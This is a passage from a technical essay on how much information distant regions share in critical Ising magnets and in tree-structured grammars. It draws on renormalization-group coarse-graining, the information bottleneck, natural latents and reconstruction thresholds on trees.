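Their results also separate local information from global information. Above T_c, doubling the circumference doubled the mutual information, as expected if it all came from spins along the cut. Below T_c, the mutual information was one bit plus an amount proportional to the circumference. The extra bit is the direction of the majority of spins, which can be determined from either half regardless of the cut's length.

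Wilms and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, a reason why the peak lies above T_c. The spins of an Ising magnet can be grouped into random clusters so that spins in the same cluster always match and spins in different clusters are independent. Cutting the magnet in two then affects only the clusters that the cut divides. At high temperatures the clusters are single spins, so the cut divides none of them. At low temperatures there is one huge cluster, which contributes one bit. At temperatures in between, the cut divides many clusters of moderate size. In their simulations, the number of divided clusters also peaked above T_c.

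These figures are for regions that touch, where much of the shared information concerns spins on either side of the cut. Such local detail should matter much less when the regions are far apart.

### The Telephone Theorem on nested rings

The Telephone Theorem applies to this magnet. The central spin is the source M₀, and Mₙ is the ring of spins at distance n. The rings form a Markov chain, so the information they contain about the central spin cannot increase as n grows.

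Below T_c, the information a ring gives about the central spin stays above zero however large the ring is. The majority direction on a large ring almost certainly matches that of the whole magnet, and the central spin usually points the same way. At T = 2 the information settles at 0.74 bits, more than the 0.58 bits available from a single distant spin, because a large ring reveals the majority direction almost without error. The information persists over distance because neighbouring rings are constrained to have the same majority direction.

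This constraint becomes certain only in the limit, like the one in Wentworth's string example. In the original post, *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth suspects that such constraints always come from averaging many independent bits of noise. The magnetised grid fits his guess. Once the majority direction is known, well-separated spins on the ring are nearly independent, and averaging them removes their individual deviations.

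The surviving information falls steeply near the transition, from 0.37 bits at one per cent below T_c to zero at T_c. The ring that most favours an upward central spin has every spin up, because turning a ring spin from down to up can never make the central spin less likely to point up. As this ring recedes, the average value of the central spin approaches the magnetisation m, which is zero at T_c. At T_c, then, even an all-up ring has no influence in the limit, so no other ring can have any.

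The approach to zero is slow, and the formula for G(r) gives an estimate of how slow. Suppose an observer sees only the average of the spins on a roughly circular ring of radius n. The squared correlation between that average and the central spin is

(average correlation between the centre and a ring spin)² / (average correlation between two ring spins).

Both averages are about 0.7 n^(−1/4), since most pairs of spins on the ring are about one radius apart. The ratio is therefore also about 0.7 n^(−1/4), which corresponds to roughly 0.5 n^(−1/4) bits. The full ring must contain at least this much information about the centre. It cannot contain much more, because by a standard scaling argument even an all-up ring biases the central spin by an amount proportional to n^(−1/8), and the square of that bias is proportional to n^(−1/4).

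The exponent depends on the shape of the network. *The critical 1-arm exponent for the ferromagnetic Ising model* (2018) gives the bias from an all-up boundary on a branching tree of spins as n^(−1/2), which also vanishes as n grows, but much faster.

On the grid, a ring of spins at distance 100 provides about 0.16 bits of information about the central spin, roughly four times as much as a single spin at that distance. A ring at distance 10,000 provides about 0.05 bits, roughly 14 times as much as a single spin at that distance. The information halves each time the ring's radius grows by a factor of 16, and it drops below 0.01 bits only at a radius of about six million spins.

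The theorem implies that no dependence remains at infinite distance, both for this magnet and for one at twice the critical temperature. All the dependence at T_c is at finite distances, which the theorem does not cover.

### Natural latents and phase changes

An online post about natural latents used the Ising magnet as an example. When neighbouring spins are only weakly correlated, distant parts of the grid are nearly independent without conditioning on anything, so the natural latent is empty. When they are strongly correlated, the natural latent is the "consensus direction" of the whole magnet, which any large enough chunk reveals. The post proposed defining phase changes in general as changes to the set of variables that are natural latents, as opposed to changes in those variables' values.

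The definition works well on either side of T_c, where the calculations above support both descriptions, but it doesn't specify the natural latent at T_c. An empty latent cannot account for the information that distant spins share. The consensus direction fails too, because a chunk no longer reveals it reliably. A critical magnet looks statistically the same at every scale, so as the grid grows, the chance that one quarter of it has a different majority from the whole approaches a fixed nonzero value, whereas below T_c that chance falls to zero.

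One reader of the post suggested that the abstractions people usually rely on break down at critical points. The reader got this impression from a complex systems textbook, which associates critical points with non-local interactions, infinite correlations and massive restructuring. The suggestion is right for the two latents in the post, but the interactions in a critical Ising magnet are as local as at any other temperature, which is why a ring still screens exactly. The reader's other example, freezing water, is a different kind of transition. Water and ice both have finite correlation lengths at the freezing point, so freezing replaces one set of useful variables with another without passing through a critical point.

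These two latents fail, but other candidates remain. The consensus direction is a single bit for the whole magnet, whereas a summary could record the magnetisation of a region as a number, or several such numbers.

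## What a region of a critical magnet tells about distant regions

The magnetisation of a region is the sum of its spins. For a block of 100 × 100 spins, recording the magnetisation takes at most 14 bits, while listing every spin takes 10,000. If the magnetisation contains nearly all the block's information about distant parts of the magnet, then a critical magnet has compact summaries even though its correlations decay slowly. Whether the magnetisation contains that much depends on how far away those parts are compared with the size of the block.

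### Replacing blocks with single spins

Physicists study critical magnets by coarse-graining, which replaces many small-scale variables with fewer variables that describe larger blocks. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the magnet's grid of spins into small blocks, replacing each block with a single "block spin", and treating the block spins as a new magnet on a coarser grid. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson developed a general theory, the renormalization group, based on repeating this step.

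With 2 × 2 blocks, each step halves all distances when they are measured in block spins. Above the critical temperature T_c, a correlation length of 100 spins becomes 50 block spins, then 25, and eventually the block spins are independent. Below T_c, they eventually all agree. At T_c, the correlation length is infinite and halving it changes nothing, so the block spins should approach a fixed point, a pattern whose statistics stay the same under further coarse-graining.

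The outcome depends on the rule for choosing block spins. Arz (2026), in *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations*, studies rules in which a unanimous block keeps its direction, a tied block gets a random one, and a three-to-one block follows its majority except with probability α. Arz proves that magnets above and below T_c end up where the theory predicts when α is between 0 and ¼. The block spins instead end up independent at every temperature when α is between ¼ and ½, even if the original magnet was strongly magnetised.

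At α = ¼, the rule amounts to copying one of the block's four spins at random. After ten steps at T_c, neighbouring block spins are copies of spins about 1,000 sites apart. They share only about 0.01 bits of information, although the blocks they represent are adjacent. A badly chosen summary can therefore discard long-range information that the block contains.

To compare candidate summaries, we need to know how fast their correlations decay. At a critical point, the correlation of a quantity with itself at distance r falls as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is its scaling dimension. In the two-dimensional Ising magnet, spin correlations fall as r^(−1/4), so the spin has Δ = 1/8. The local energy, which measures how well neighbouring spins match, has Δ = 1, so its correlations fall as r^(−2). As *Tensor renormalization group approach to critical phenomena via symmetry-twisted partition functions* (2026)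 explains, the theory of this critical point has only three basic quantities: a constant, the spin and the energy. Every other quantity belongs to the family of one of these three, and its dimension is higher than that basic quantity's by a whole number. For example, the difference in magnetisation between a region's left and right halves belongs to the spin's family and has Δ = 1⅛.

### The information bottleneck

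Instead of choosing a coarse-graining rule by intuition, a researcher can look for the summary that best predicts distant spins. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced for compressing data, makes this search precise. Let V be the region to summarise, E (for environment) the distant part of the system, and H the summary. The method chooses H to minimise

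I(V; H) − β I(H; E).

The first term is the number of bits that H stores about V, and the second contains the number of bits that H provides about E. The constant β sets how many bits of storage are worth using to gain one bit about E. At β = 10, it is worth using up to ten.

A buffer of spins separates V from E. Without it, H would fill up with details of V's edge that affect only neighboring spins.

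Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, use a variant in which H has a fixed form, such as a single spin, and there is no penalty on how much information H stores. They choose the H with the largest I(H; E), which they call the real-space mutual information. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, show that the bottleneck becomes this variant in the limit of very large β when H can take only a fixed number of values.

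The renormalization group coarse-grains repeatedly, so it matters whether optimally compressing an optimal summary gives a result that is still optimal for the original data. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, prove that it does when all the variables are Gaussian. Ising spins are not Gaussian, and no such proof covers them.

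### Why magnetisation is the best summary on a long cylinder

Gordon and colleagues derive the best H for a critical system on a long cylinder whose rings each have L spins. V and E are two stretches of the cylinder, separated by a buffer L_B rings long.

From ring to ring, the magnet behaves like the two-letter chain, with a whole ring in place of each letter. The chain's second eigenvalue set how fast the influence of one letter faded. A ring has many more possible arrangements, so its transfer matrix has many more eigenvectors, and at T_c each of them corresponds to a quantity with some scaling dimension Δ. When L is large, each further ring multiplies that eigenvector's contribution by e^(−2πΔ/L). Crossing the whole buffer multiplies it by

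ε = e^(−2πΔ L_B / L).

Quantities with a low Δ fade most slowly. If the buffer is wide enough, we can neglect all of them except the one with the lowest Δ above zero, and the joint probability of an arrangement v of V and an arrangement e of E is approximately

P(v, e) ≈ P(v) P(e) (1 + ε r_v r_e).

Here r_v is a number that depends only on the spins along V's edge, and r_e is its counterpart for E. Both have mean zero and variance one.

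In this formula, V affects the forecast of E only through r_v, so a summary gains nothing by distinguishing arrangements of V that have the same r_v. Gordon and colleagues substitute the formula into the equations for the optimal H and confirm that H depends on V only through r_v. For the Ising magnet, where the spin has the lowest dimension, they identify r_v with the magnetisation of V's edge.

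Their solution also gives the exchange rate at which storage becomes worthwhile. Below a critical β, the best H stores nothing at all. That critical value is 1/ε², where

ε² = e^(−4πΔ L_B / L).

| Quantity | Δ | ε² when L_B = L | ε² when L_B = 3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetisation | 1/8 | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Energy | 1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With a buffer as long as the cylinder's circumference, storing the magnetisation is worthwhile once one bit of information about E justifies using 4.8 bits of storage. With a buffer three times as long, this threshold rises to 111 bits. For a summary that records only the energy, the threshold is about 290,000 bits with the shorter buffer and 2 × 10¹⁶ bits with the longer one.

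When dependence is weak, ε² corresponds to ε²/(2 ln 2) bits of shared information, so the magnetisation provides about 0.15 bits about E across the shorter buffer and 0.006 bits across the longer one.

An exact summary would still need nearly all the detail of V's edge, but when L_B = L, the single number r_v loses only a few millionths of a bit.

### A test on a cylinder three spins round

Gordon and colleagues checked the prediction numerically for the critical Ising magnet. They gave the magnet's probability distribution to a standard information bottleneck algorithm and let H be a single spin. Below the predicted β, the algorithm set H at random. Above it, H depended on the magnetisation of V's edge, and the probability that H pointed up closely followed the predicted curve.

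The cylinder in this test was only three spins in circumference. Any two arrangements of a three-spin ring with the same number of up spins are rotations of each other, so a summary that treats rotated rings alike can depend only on the edge's magnetisation. The test is good evidence for the predicted threshold and curve, but it could not have shown that another feature of the edge was a better summary than the magnetisation.

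Even on this cylinder, r_v is not exactly proportional to the magnetisation. An all-up edge has three times the magnetisation of an edge with two spins up and one down, but its r_v, calculated from the eigenvectors, is only about 2.4 times as large. The small size affects the scaling dimensions less. The exact eigenvalues for three spins correspond to Δ = 0.132 for the magnetisation and 0.92 for the energy, close to the large-cylinder values of 0.125 and 1.

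### In the plane, the ratio of distance to size is what counts

The cylinder exaggerates how quickly everything except the magnetisation fades, because all influence must travel along a narrow tube. A conformal map, which stretches some places more than others but preserves angles, can turn the cylinder into part of a plane. Dmitry Chelkak and Stanislav Smirnov have proved that the large-scale statistics of the critical Ising magnet keep their form under such maps. Under this map, V becomes a disc of radius R, and E becomes everything farther than r from the disc's centre. A buffer with L_B = L becomes the gap between them, with r equal to 535 times R.

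In the plane, ε² becomes (R/r)^(2Δ). For the magnetisation, this falls as the −1/4 power of distance, as does a distant ring's information about the central spin.

Two separate regions share less, since neither surrounds the other. Suppose each has size R and their centres are r apart. The average correlation between a spin in one region and a spin in the other is proportional to r^(−2Δ), while the average between two spins in the same region is proportional to R^(−2Δ). Dividing the first average by the second gives the correlation between the two magnetisations, which is about (R/r)^(2Δ). The shared information is proportional to the square of this correlation:

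I ∝ (R/r)^(4Δ).

Other quantities follow the same law with their own Δ.

| r / R | Magnetisation, (R/r)^(1/2) | Energy, (R/r)^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 10⁻¹² |

For two discs far apart, multiplying these figures by about 0.7 gives the information they share, in bits. Discs whose centres are ten radii apart share about 0.23 bits through their magnetisation and less than 0.0001 bits through their energy.

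Cardy (2013), in *Some Results on Mutual Information of Disjoint Regions in Higher Dimensions*, derives the same power law for critical quantum systems in their lowest-energy state. *Mutual information from modular flow in CFTs* (2024) also finds that shared information falls as the square of the slowest-decaying correlation. Both results concern quantum states, so they apply to a classical magnet only by analogy. Klich, Rajagopal and Vaman (2026), in *Mutual Information of Measurement in Conformal Field Theories*, come closer to the classical case because they study the outcomes of measuring one quantity along a line, which are classical data. For distant intervals, they find the exponent 4Δ. They work out only the case Δ = 1 in full and expect the other cases to follow, and their method treats the outcomes as nearly Gaussian.

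The scaling dimensions differ in three-dimensional space, where Cardy gives about 0.52 for the magnetisation and 1.41 for the energy in the Ising theory. By the same estimate, the information two regions share through their magnetisation falls roughly as the inverse square of distance, and the information shared through their energy falls faster than the inverse fifth power.

The power law depends on R and r only through their ratio. Two blocks ten spins wide and 100 apart share about as much information as two blocks a million spins wide and ten million apart. Summaries of larger blocks do not need to record the magnetisation more precisely either. If the magnetisation followed a bell curve, its sign alone would keep 64 per cent of the information the full value gives about a distant region, and a few more bits would keep nearly all of it. So if r grows in proportion to R, the summary stays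 compact however large the regions become.

A more accurate summary needs more entries, starting with the energy, then the differences in magnetisation across the region, and so on. According to *Lectures on entanglement in quantum field theory* (2022), one could in principle recover the complete list of scaling dimensions from the exact amount of information regions share at every distance, because each quantity adds a term that falls with distance at its own rate. The list has no end, but the later entries hardly matter at large r/R.

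### When the regions are close together

A compact summary can't hold everything two regions share when the gap between them is narrow compared with their size. Suppose two blocks of side R face each other across a gap of width g, where g is much smaller than R. Their facing edges divide into about R/g stretches of length g. Each stretch shares a roughly fixed amount of information with the one opposite, mostly about local fluctuations that can't be inferred from the other stretches. The total shared information therefore grows roughly as R/g, so if the blocks grow while the gap stays the same, no summary of bounded size can keep all of it.

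In the extreme case, where two regions touch, the information they share above T_c is proportional to the length of their common boundary. Wilms and colleagues found this, and *Machine-learning Iterative Calculation of Entropy for Physical Systems* (2020) confirms it.

A single row of spins taken from the critical grid behaves differently, because its two halves meet at a point instead of along a line. Lau and Grassberger (2012), in *Information theoretic aspects of the two-dimensional Ising model*, found numerically that the information shared by the two halves grows as the logarithm of the row's length. Klich and colleagues also obtain logarithmic growth for touching intervals in their models.

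Grouping the spins by their distance from the cut explains the logarithm. On each side, the first group contains the spins between one and two sites from the cut, the next those between two and four, the next those between four and eight, and so on. The ratio of the distance between the left and right groups to their size is the same at every scale, so each pair shares about the same amount of information. Doubling the length of the row adds only one more pair, so a row of a million spins has about 20 pairs. The shared information therefore grows very slowly, even though correlations along the row follow the same power law as in the rest of the grid.

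### How many quantities decay slowly

A power law with Δ = 1/8 does not by itself imply that one number is enough for a good summary. Gordon and colleagues assume that a single quantity has the lowest dimension. If 100 independent critical magnets are stacked and the 100 spins at each site count as one variable, correlations still fall as r^(−1/4). But the stack has 100 separate magnetisations with the same dimension, so none becomes negligible relative to the others at any distance. A good summary needs all 100, just as it needed a letter from every chain in the example of 100 parallel two-letter chains.

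The compact summary of a critical magnet is also not a natural latent. When r/R is 10, the magnetisations of two regions have a correlation of about 0.56. Each region provides useful evidence about the other, but they don't both determine some common value, as redundancy requires. The correlation weakens as the regions move farther apart.

### Block spins may not screen each other off

Once the original spins on a ring are fixed, the spins inside it are exactly independent of those outside. This may not hold for a ring of block spins, because averaging over the discarded spins can create new dependences between distant block spins. The coarse-grained magnet may therefore not be as simple as the original.

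van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, proved that the problem can be severe. For several standard rules, block spins from an Ising magnet at low temperature do not follow any reasonable energy formula. Their definition of "reasonable" is generous: it allows interactions among any number of spins at any distance, provided that the total strength of the interactions affecting each spin is finite.

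An example by Robert Israel shows what goes wrong. Suppose we keep every second spin in each direction and discard the rest, and the kept spins happen to form a perfect checkerboard of ups and downs. The opposite pulls on a discarded spin midway between two kept ones cancel, so the discarded spins behave like a magnet of their own. Below about 58 per cent of T_c, this magnet can magnetise either up or down, and kept spins arbitrarily far away can determine which. Reversing its direction changes the odds that a kept spin at the centre points up, even though every kept spin in between stays fixed.

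One reply is that such arrangements are extremely rare. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*, a review by van Enter, describes attempts to rescue the theory by excluding them. This reply is even stronger when the question is about information, because conditional mutual information averages over all arrangements, and a checkerboard that almost never covers a large area contributes almost nothing to the average.

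The proofs also mainly concern low temperatures. Van Enter reports that Haller and Kennedy proved for two particular rules that one step of coarse-graining is well behaved at temperatures that include a critical point, while other researchers constructed rules that fail at a critical point. Whether repeated coarse-graining has a well-behaved energy formula at criticality is still an open question, according to Arz (2026). A newer method represents the magnet as a network of tensors (tables of numbers with several indices) and coarse-grains the network instead of the spins. Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov obtain rigorous results with this method in *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance* (2025), but their results for the Ising magnet cover only temperatures above about 3.7 times T_c. They hope to extend the method to the critical point.

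Some physicists suggest ignoring energy formulas and following only the block spins' probabilities, which always exist. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal answer that this cannot recover the whole theory. For instance, the rate at which the correlation length grows as the magnet approaches T_c relates probabilities to temperature, which enters through the energy formula. Their objection matters for the renormalization group but not for the size of a summary, because mutual information depends only on probabilities, and Gordon and colleagues derive their result from the original spins, whose interactions are local.

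Lenggenhager and colleagues argue instead that long-range interactions arise when summaries lose information. They consider a chain cut into blocks that interact only with their neighbours, and suppose that a summary H keeps all the information in block V about the spins beyond its neighbouring blocks. Given V, the distant spins on the left are independent of those on the right. Since H gives the same predictions as V, the two sides are also independent given H. The block summaries therefore need no direct interactions that jump over H, and the range of interactions does not increase. The argument extends to higher dimensions, under mild extra assumptions, when a whole line or surface of blocks replaces the single block.

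The theorem requires H to be a perfect summary, and Lenggenhager and colleagues acknowledge that a summary of fixed size usually can't be. They have no general proof for imperfect summaries, but in a solvable chain of Ising spins they find that the unwanted long-range interactions weaken as H keeps more information. In the two-dimensional magnet, a perfect summary has to record nearly the whole edge of each block, so the theorem guarantees local interactions there only if the summary isn't compact.

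### Universality is evidence about a different kind of simplicity

Very different materials behave alike at their critical points, a phenomenon physicists call universality. For example, a fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable has the same critical exponents as certain magnets, meaning that its correlations and other properties follow the same powers.

The renormalization group explains universality by tracking how a system's parameters change under coarse-graining. In a two-dimensional magnet, doubling the block size multiplies a parameter by 2^(2−Δ), where Δ is the scaling dimension of the quantity it controls. A small gap between the temperature and T_c controls the energy, so it doubles. A weak external magnetic field controls the spin, so it grows by a factor of about 3.7. Parameters that control quantities with Δ above 2 shrink towards zero, and most of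 the differences between materials shrink with them. After many steps, only the temperature gap and the field still matter.

This explanation relies on interactions staying short-ranged. Van Enter and colleagues point out that adding interactions that weaken slowly enough with distance can change the critical exponents, which is one reason they resist rescuing the theory by allowing longer-ranged energy formulas. Philosophers also disagree about the explanation, because fixed points exist only for infinite systems and real magnets are finite. In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) argue that a fixed point can be indispensable to the explanation without corresponding to anything in a real magnet.

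Universality is indirect evidence for compact summaries, because both depend on having few quantities with low scaling dimensions. But a system with few parameters need not have a small summary for each of its regions. Kline and Palmer use a fluid to distinguish these two kinds of simplicity. Its laws of motion require only a few constants, such as viscosity. It is a separate fact that only a few collective patterns matter at any moment, out of the vast number of ways its molecules could be arranged.

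The temperature is the same throughout a magnet, so knowing it does not help predict whether a particular region points up or down. The region's magnetisation does help, and it varies between regions even when every parameter is fixed.

The number of parameters needed to describe a system doesn't determine how much information its parts share. A machine that tosses a fair coin a million times and prints the results twice has only two parameters, the number of tosses and the number of copies, but its two printouts share a million bits. A hot magnet in which every pair of neighbours has its own interaction strength may need millions of parameters, yet its distant regions share almost no information.

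## Grammars and other trees, where a power law goes with a small summary

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree. The sentence splits into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the noun phrase splits into smaller parts, and so on down to single words. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for such splitting. Each rule replaces one symbol with a short string of symbols, and the choice of rule depends only on the symbol being replaced. If each rule also has a probability, the grammar can generate random text.

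Two words at opposite ends of a long text can be only a few steps apart on the tree. This is enough to turn exponential decay into a power law.

### From steps on a tree to distance in a text

In one model, each node of a binary tree holds a symbol, either +1 or −1. A fair coin toss decides the symbol at the root, at the top of the tree. Every symbol produces two symbols below it, and each of these independently copies its parent with probability (1 + θ)/2 and otherwise takes the opposite value. After n rounds, the bottom row has 2^n symbols, called leaves, which form the text. The symbols above the leaves are hidden.

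Along any path down the tree, the symbols form a two-letter Markov chain, so each edge multiplies the correlation by θ. At θ = 0.9, a child matches its parent 95 per cent of the time. The only path between two leaves goes up to their nearest common ancestor and back down. If that ancestor is h levels up, the path has 2h edges and the leaves have correlation θ^(2h).

Let C(r) be the covariance between leaves r places apart, averaged over all positions in a very long text. (For these symbols, covariance and correlation are the same.) Two leaves 2r places apart have parents exactly r places apart in the row above. That row has the same statistics as the bottom one, and the two extra edges contribute a factor of θ each, so

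C(2r) = θ² C(r).

Doubling the distance always divides the covariance by the same number, so the covariance follows a power law, r^(−2 log₂(1/θ)). Mutual information also follows a power law, with twice that exponent. For θ = 0.9, the two exponents are 0.30 and 0.61.

The path between two leaves 1,024 places apart usually has 22 or 24 edges, and the average covariance at that distance is about 0.08. In a chain with the same noise at every step, the path would have 1,024 edges, and the correlation would be about 10⁻⁴⁷.

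The power law describes the average over positions, and individual pairs can differ from it a good deal. For example, the two leaves in the middle of the text are neighbours, but their nearest common ancestor is the root.

Lin and Tegmark prove that power laws also occur with larger alphabets, with the second eigenvalue of the copying probabilities replacing θ. If each symbol produces q others, leaves r places apart in the sequence are about 2 log_q r edges apart in the tree. The children need not be independent either. "God" and "dog" are different words in English, so a realistic rule has to generate several symbols jointly. But a joint choice affects a pair of leaves only at their last common ancestor. Below it, each branch is a Markov chain, so the exponent stays the same.

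Some context-free grammars don't produce power laws. The simplest ones add one word at a time from left to right, which makes them equivalent to hidden Markov models, and their correlations decay exponentially. Lin and Tegmark expect power laws to persist when branches end at different depths, as they do in a realistic grammar, but their argument is informal.

Correlations in the tree follow a power law for every θ between 0 and 1, whereas those in the magnet do so only at the critical temperature.

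### One symbol screens off a whole phrase

"The dog that chased the cats" can be the subject of "is asleep" but not of "are asleep". In a simple grammar of English, the rest of the sentence depends on this phrase only through its label, "singular noun phrase", which is the same whether the phrase has two words or two hundred. In general, given the symbol at the top of a subtree, the leaves below it are independent of everything else in the text.

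A single hidden symbol is enough to screen a stretch of 1,024 leaves that makes up one subtree, whereas a block of 32 × 32 spins in the magnet needs a ring of 128 spins around it.

A cut at an arbitrary place needs a few more symbols. If we cut a text of 1,024 leaves after the 700th, the first 700 leaves consist of complete subtrees with 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4 leaves. Given the symbols at the tops of these six subtrees, the two sides of the cut are independent. Each size of subtree occurs at most once, so a text of length L never needs more than about log₂ L symbols, which is 10 for this text and 20 for a text of a million leaves.

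A reader who sees only the text doesn't have the hidden symbols, but can compute the expected value of each one from the leaves below it. A leaf's expected value is the leaf itself, +1 or −1. If two children have expected values y₁ and y₂, their parent has

y = θ(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + θ² y₁ y₂).

At θ = 0.9, two leaves that are both +1 give their parent an expected value of 0.994, and two that disagree give it zero. Applying the formula level by level, which is called belief propagation, gives each subtree a single number containing all the information its leaves provide about the rest of the text. Six numbers therefore summarize the first 700 leaves exactly. As with hidden Markov models, these numbers can take very many values, so recording them exactly may take many digits.

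### When the leaves reveal the root

A hidden symbol is of little use to a reader who can't infer it from the text. *Likelihood-Based Root State Reconstruction on a Tree* (2025) describes this inference problem as a competition between noise along the edges, which destroys information about the root, and branching, which makes more and more copies of what remains.

On the binary tree, a leaf n levels down has correlation θ^n with the root, so it alone gives information about the root proportional to θ^(2n). There are 2^n leaves. If together they give no more information than the sum of what each gives alone, the total is at most a constant times (2θ²)^n, which goes to zero as the tree grows when 2θ² is less than 1.

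Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) prove in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* that the leaves together give no more information about the root than the sum of what each gives alone. This limit doesn't hold for all sources of information, since two coins together can reveal what neither reveals alone. The proof compares the tree with a "stringy" tree in which every leaf has its own separate path to the root. The leaves of the stringy tree are independent given the root, so they obey the limit. Adding the right noise to them produces the same statistics as the original leaves, so the original leaves contain no more information about the root than the stringy tree's leaves do.

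When 2θ² is greater than 1, the average of the leaves is enough to infer something about the root. The squared correlation between the two approaches 2 − 1/θ², which is 0.77 for θ = 0.9. Recovery is therefore possible when θ is above about 0.707 and impossible below it. Here "recovery" means guessing the root better than chance by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero as the tree grows, so the guess may still often be wrong.

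| | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Child matches parent | 95% | 80% |
| Covariance falls as | r^(−0.30) | r^(−1.47) |
| Mutual information falls as | r^(−0.61) | r^(−2.95) |
| 2θ² | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| Information about the root in 1,024 leaves | 0.55 to 0.88 bits | at most 0.03 bits |
| Information about the root in a million leaves | 0.55 to 0.88 bits | at most 0.001 bits |

The threshold is also the point at which covariance falls exactly as 1/r. If covariance falls as r^(−a) and the tree has N leaves, the root contributes θ^(2n), which equals N^(−a), to the variance of the leaves' average. When a is greater than 1, the covariances between leaves are small enough that the variance of the average falls as 1/N, as it would for independent coin tosses. The root's contribution falls faster and becomes negligible. When a is less than 1, the total variance also falls as N^(−a), so the root's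 share of it stays constant.

At θ = 0.6, typical leaves reveal almost nothing about the root of a large tree, but exceptional leaves can be informative. If all the leaves are +1, the formula for y gives an 87 per cent chance that the root is +1, however deep the tree. Evans and colleagues note that setting all the leaves to +1 affects the root whenever θ is above 1/2, which is lower than the threshold for recovery. In the critical magnet, by contrast, even when every spin on a ring is +1, the ring's influence on the centre shrinks to zero as the ring gets farther away.

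The threshold also affects how much information the two sides of a cut share. At θ = 0.6, they share at most about 2.9 bits, wherever the cut falls and however long the text is. The shared information can't exceed the sum of what each subtree's leaves reveal about its top symbol, and large subtrees add almost nothing to that sum. At θ = 0.9, large subtrees contribute more. The two sides of a cut in the middle still share at most 0.55 bits, because only the root connects them. But a cut one third of the way along puts subtrees of every size on alternating sides, and the shared information grows as the logarithm of the text's length.

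### Building the summary one level at a time

Averaging all the leaves requires a count, which takes about n bits for a tree of n levels. Another method uses less memory by keeping one bit per hidden symbol, set by a majority vote among its children's bits, and repeating the vote at each higher level. This resembles replacing blocks of a magnet with block spins, and it can discard information that the leaves contain. On a tree where each symbol has three children, Evans and colleagues report that repeated majority votes recover the root only if θ is above 0.67. A single vote among all the leaves works for θ down to 0.58.

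Evans and colleagues conjectured that every method with a fixed amount of memory per symbol fails before the true threshold. Jain, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation*, proved this for trees where every symbol has the same number of children. If each symbol can pass only one of K possible messages to its parent, recovery fails within some distance of the threshold, and that distance shrinks as a power of K. The number of bits per message therefore has to grow only as the logarithm of the inverse of θ's distance from the threshold.

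This result concerns how the summary is constructed. After the full calculation, one bit is enough to record the best guess of the root. A compact summary may therefore exist even though no procedure that compresses as severely at every level can find it.

### Copied strings and natural latents

Wentworth's example of copied strings is a tree of this kind. Someone cuts two pieces to match an original string, then two pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of variance σ² in every cut. The errors in the first generation add σ²/2 to the variance of the final average, those in the second add σ²/4, and so on. The total never exceeds σ², so the average of the last generation gives the original length to within about σ, however many generations there are.

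The example has no threshold because, apart from the errors, each copy keeps its parent's full length. A threshold appears if the person cutting the string has a standard length in mind and each copy keeps only a fraction θ of its parent's deviation from that standard. The original deviation is then multiplied by θ in every generation, and the average preserves information about it only if 2θ² is greater than 1. The information survives if each copy keeps 90 per cent of its parent's deviation, but is eventually lost if each keeps 60 per cent. *Phase transition on the convergence rate of parameter estimation* (2014) cites a similar result by Mossel and colleagues for biological traits that drift back towards a mean as species branch.

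The Telephone Theorem covers both cases, with the levels of the tree as the nested blankets. At θ = 0.9, the information about the root settles above 0.55 bits, and the averages of successive levels, rescaled by θ, agree more and more closely. At θ = 0.6, the information goes to zero. Correlations between leaves follow a power law in both cases.

Redundancy, the second of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent, is a stricter requirement than recovery. If the parts are the two halves of the text, the root mediates between them exactly, but at θ = 0.9 each half leaves between 0.29 and 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the root. The lower figure is the uncertainty that would remain even if a reader knew the symbol at the top of that half. The two halves share at most 0.55 bits, so this error is too large, relative to what the root explains, for the root to be a good natural latent.

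More branching at the top solves this when θ is high enough. Suppose the root is the topic of a book and produces 200 chapters, each of which is a long binary tree with θ = 0.9. Any 100 chapters then determine the topic almost with certainty, so the topic is a good natural latent for the two halves of the book. At θ = 0.6, the topic is not a good natural latent if the chapters are long enough, because each chapter reveals almost nothing about its own top symbol.

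### Rules that choose several symbols together

Grammars can make the root recoverable in a way that independent copying can't. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies text from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of random grammars that researchers use to generate training data for neural networks. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, and each rule produces a string of s symbols. The rules are random except that no string can have two different parents.

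One of their examples has 32 symbols at each level and eight rules per symbol, each producing a pair, so 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are legal. The correlation between leaves falls in steps, one for each level of the tree, and approximates a power law with exponent log m / log s, which here is log 8 / log 2 = 3.

That is much faster than 1/r, so on a tree of independent copies the root would be lost. Here the leaves determine the root, because a reader can replace each pair of leaves with its only possible parent and repeat this row by row up to the root.

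Counting symbols would not work. *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition* explains that, when each symbol has k children, the symbol counts at the leaves contain lasting information about the root only if k|λ₂|² is greater than 1, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of the copying probabilities. For two symbols with symmetric errors, no method can recover information about the root unless this condition holds. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* proves that the same is true when the errors are slightly asymmetric, but notes that strong asymmetry or a large alphabet can make recovery possible when k|λ₂|² is below 1.

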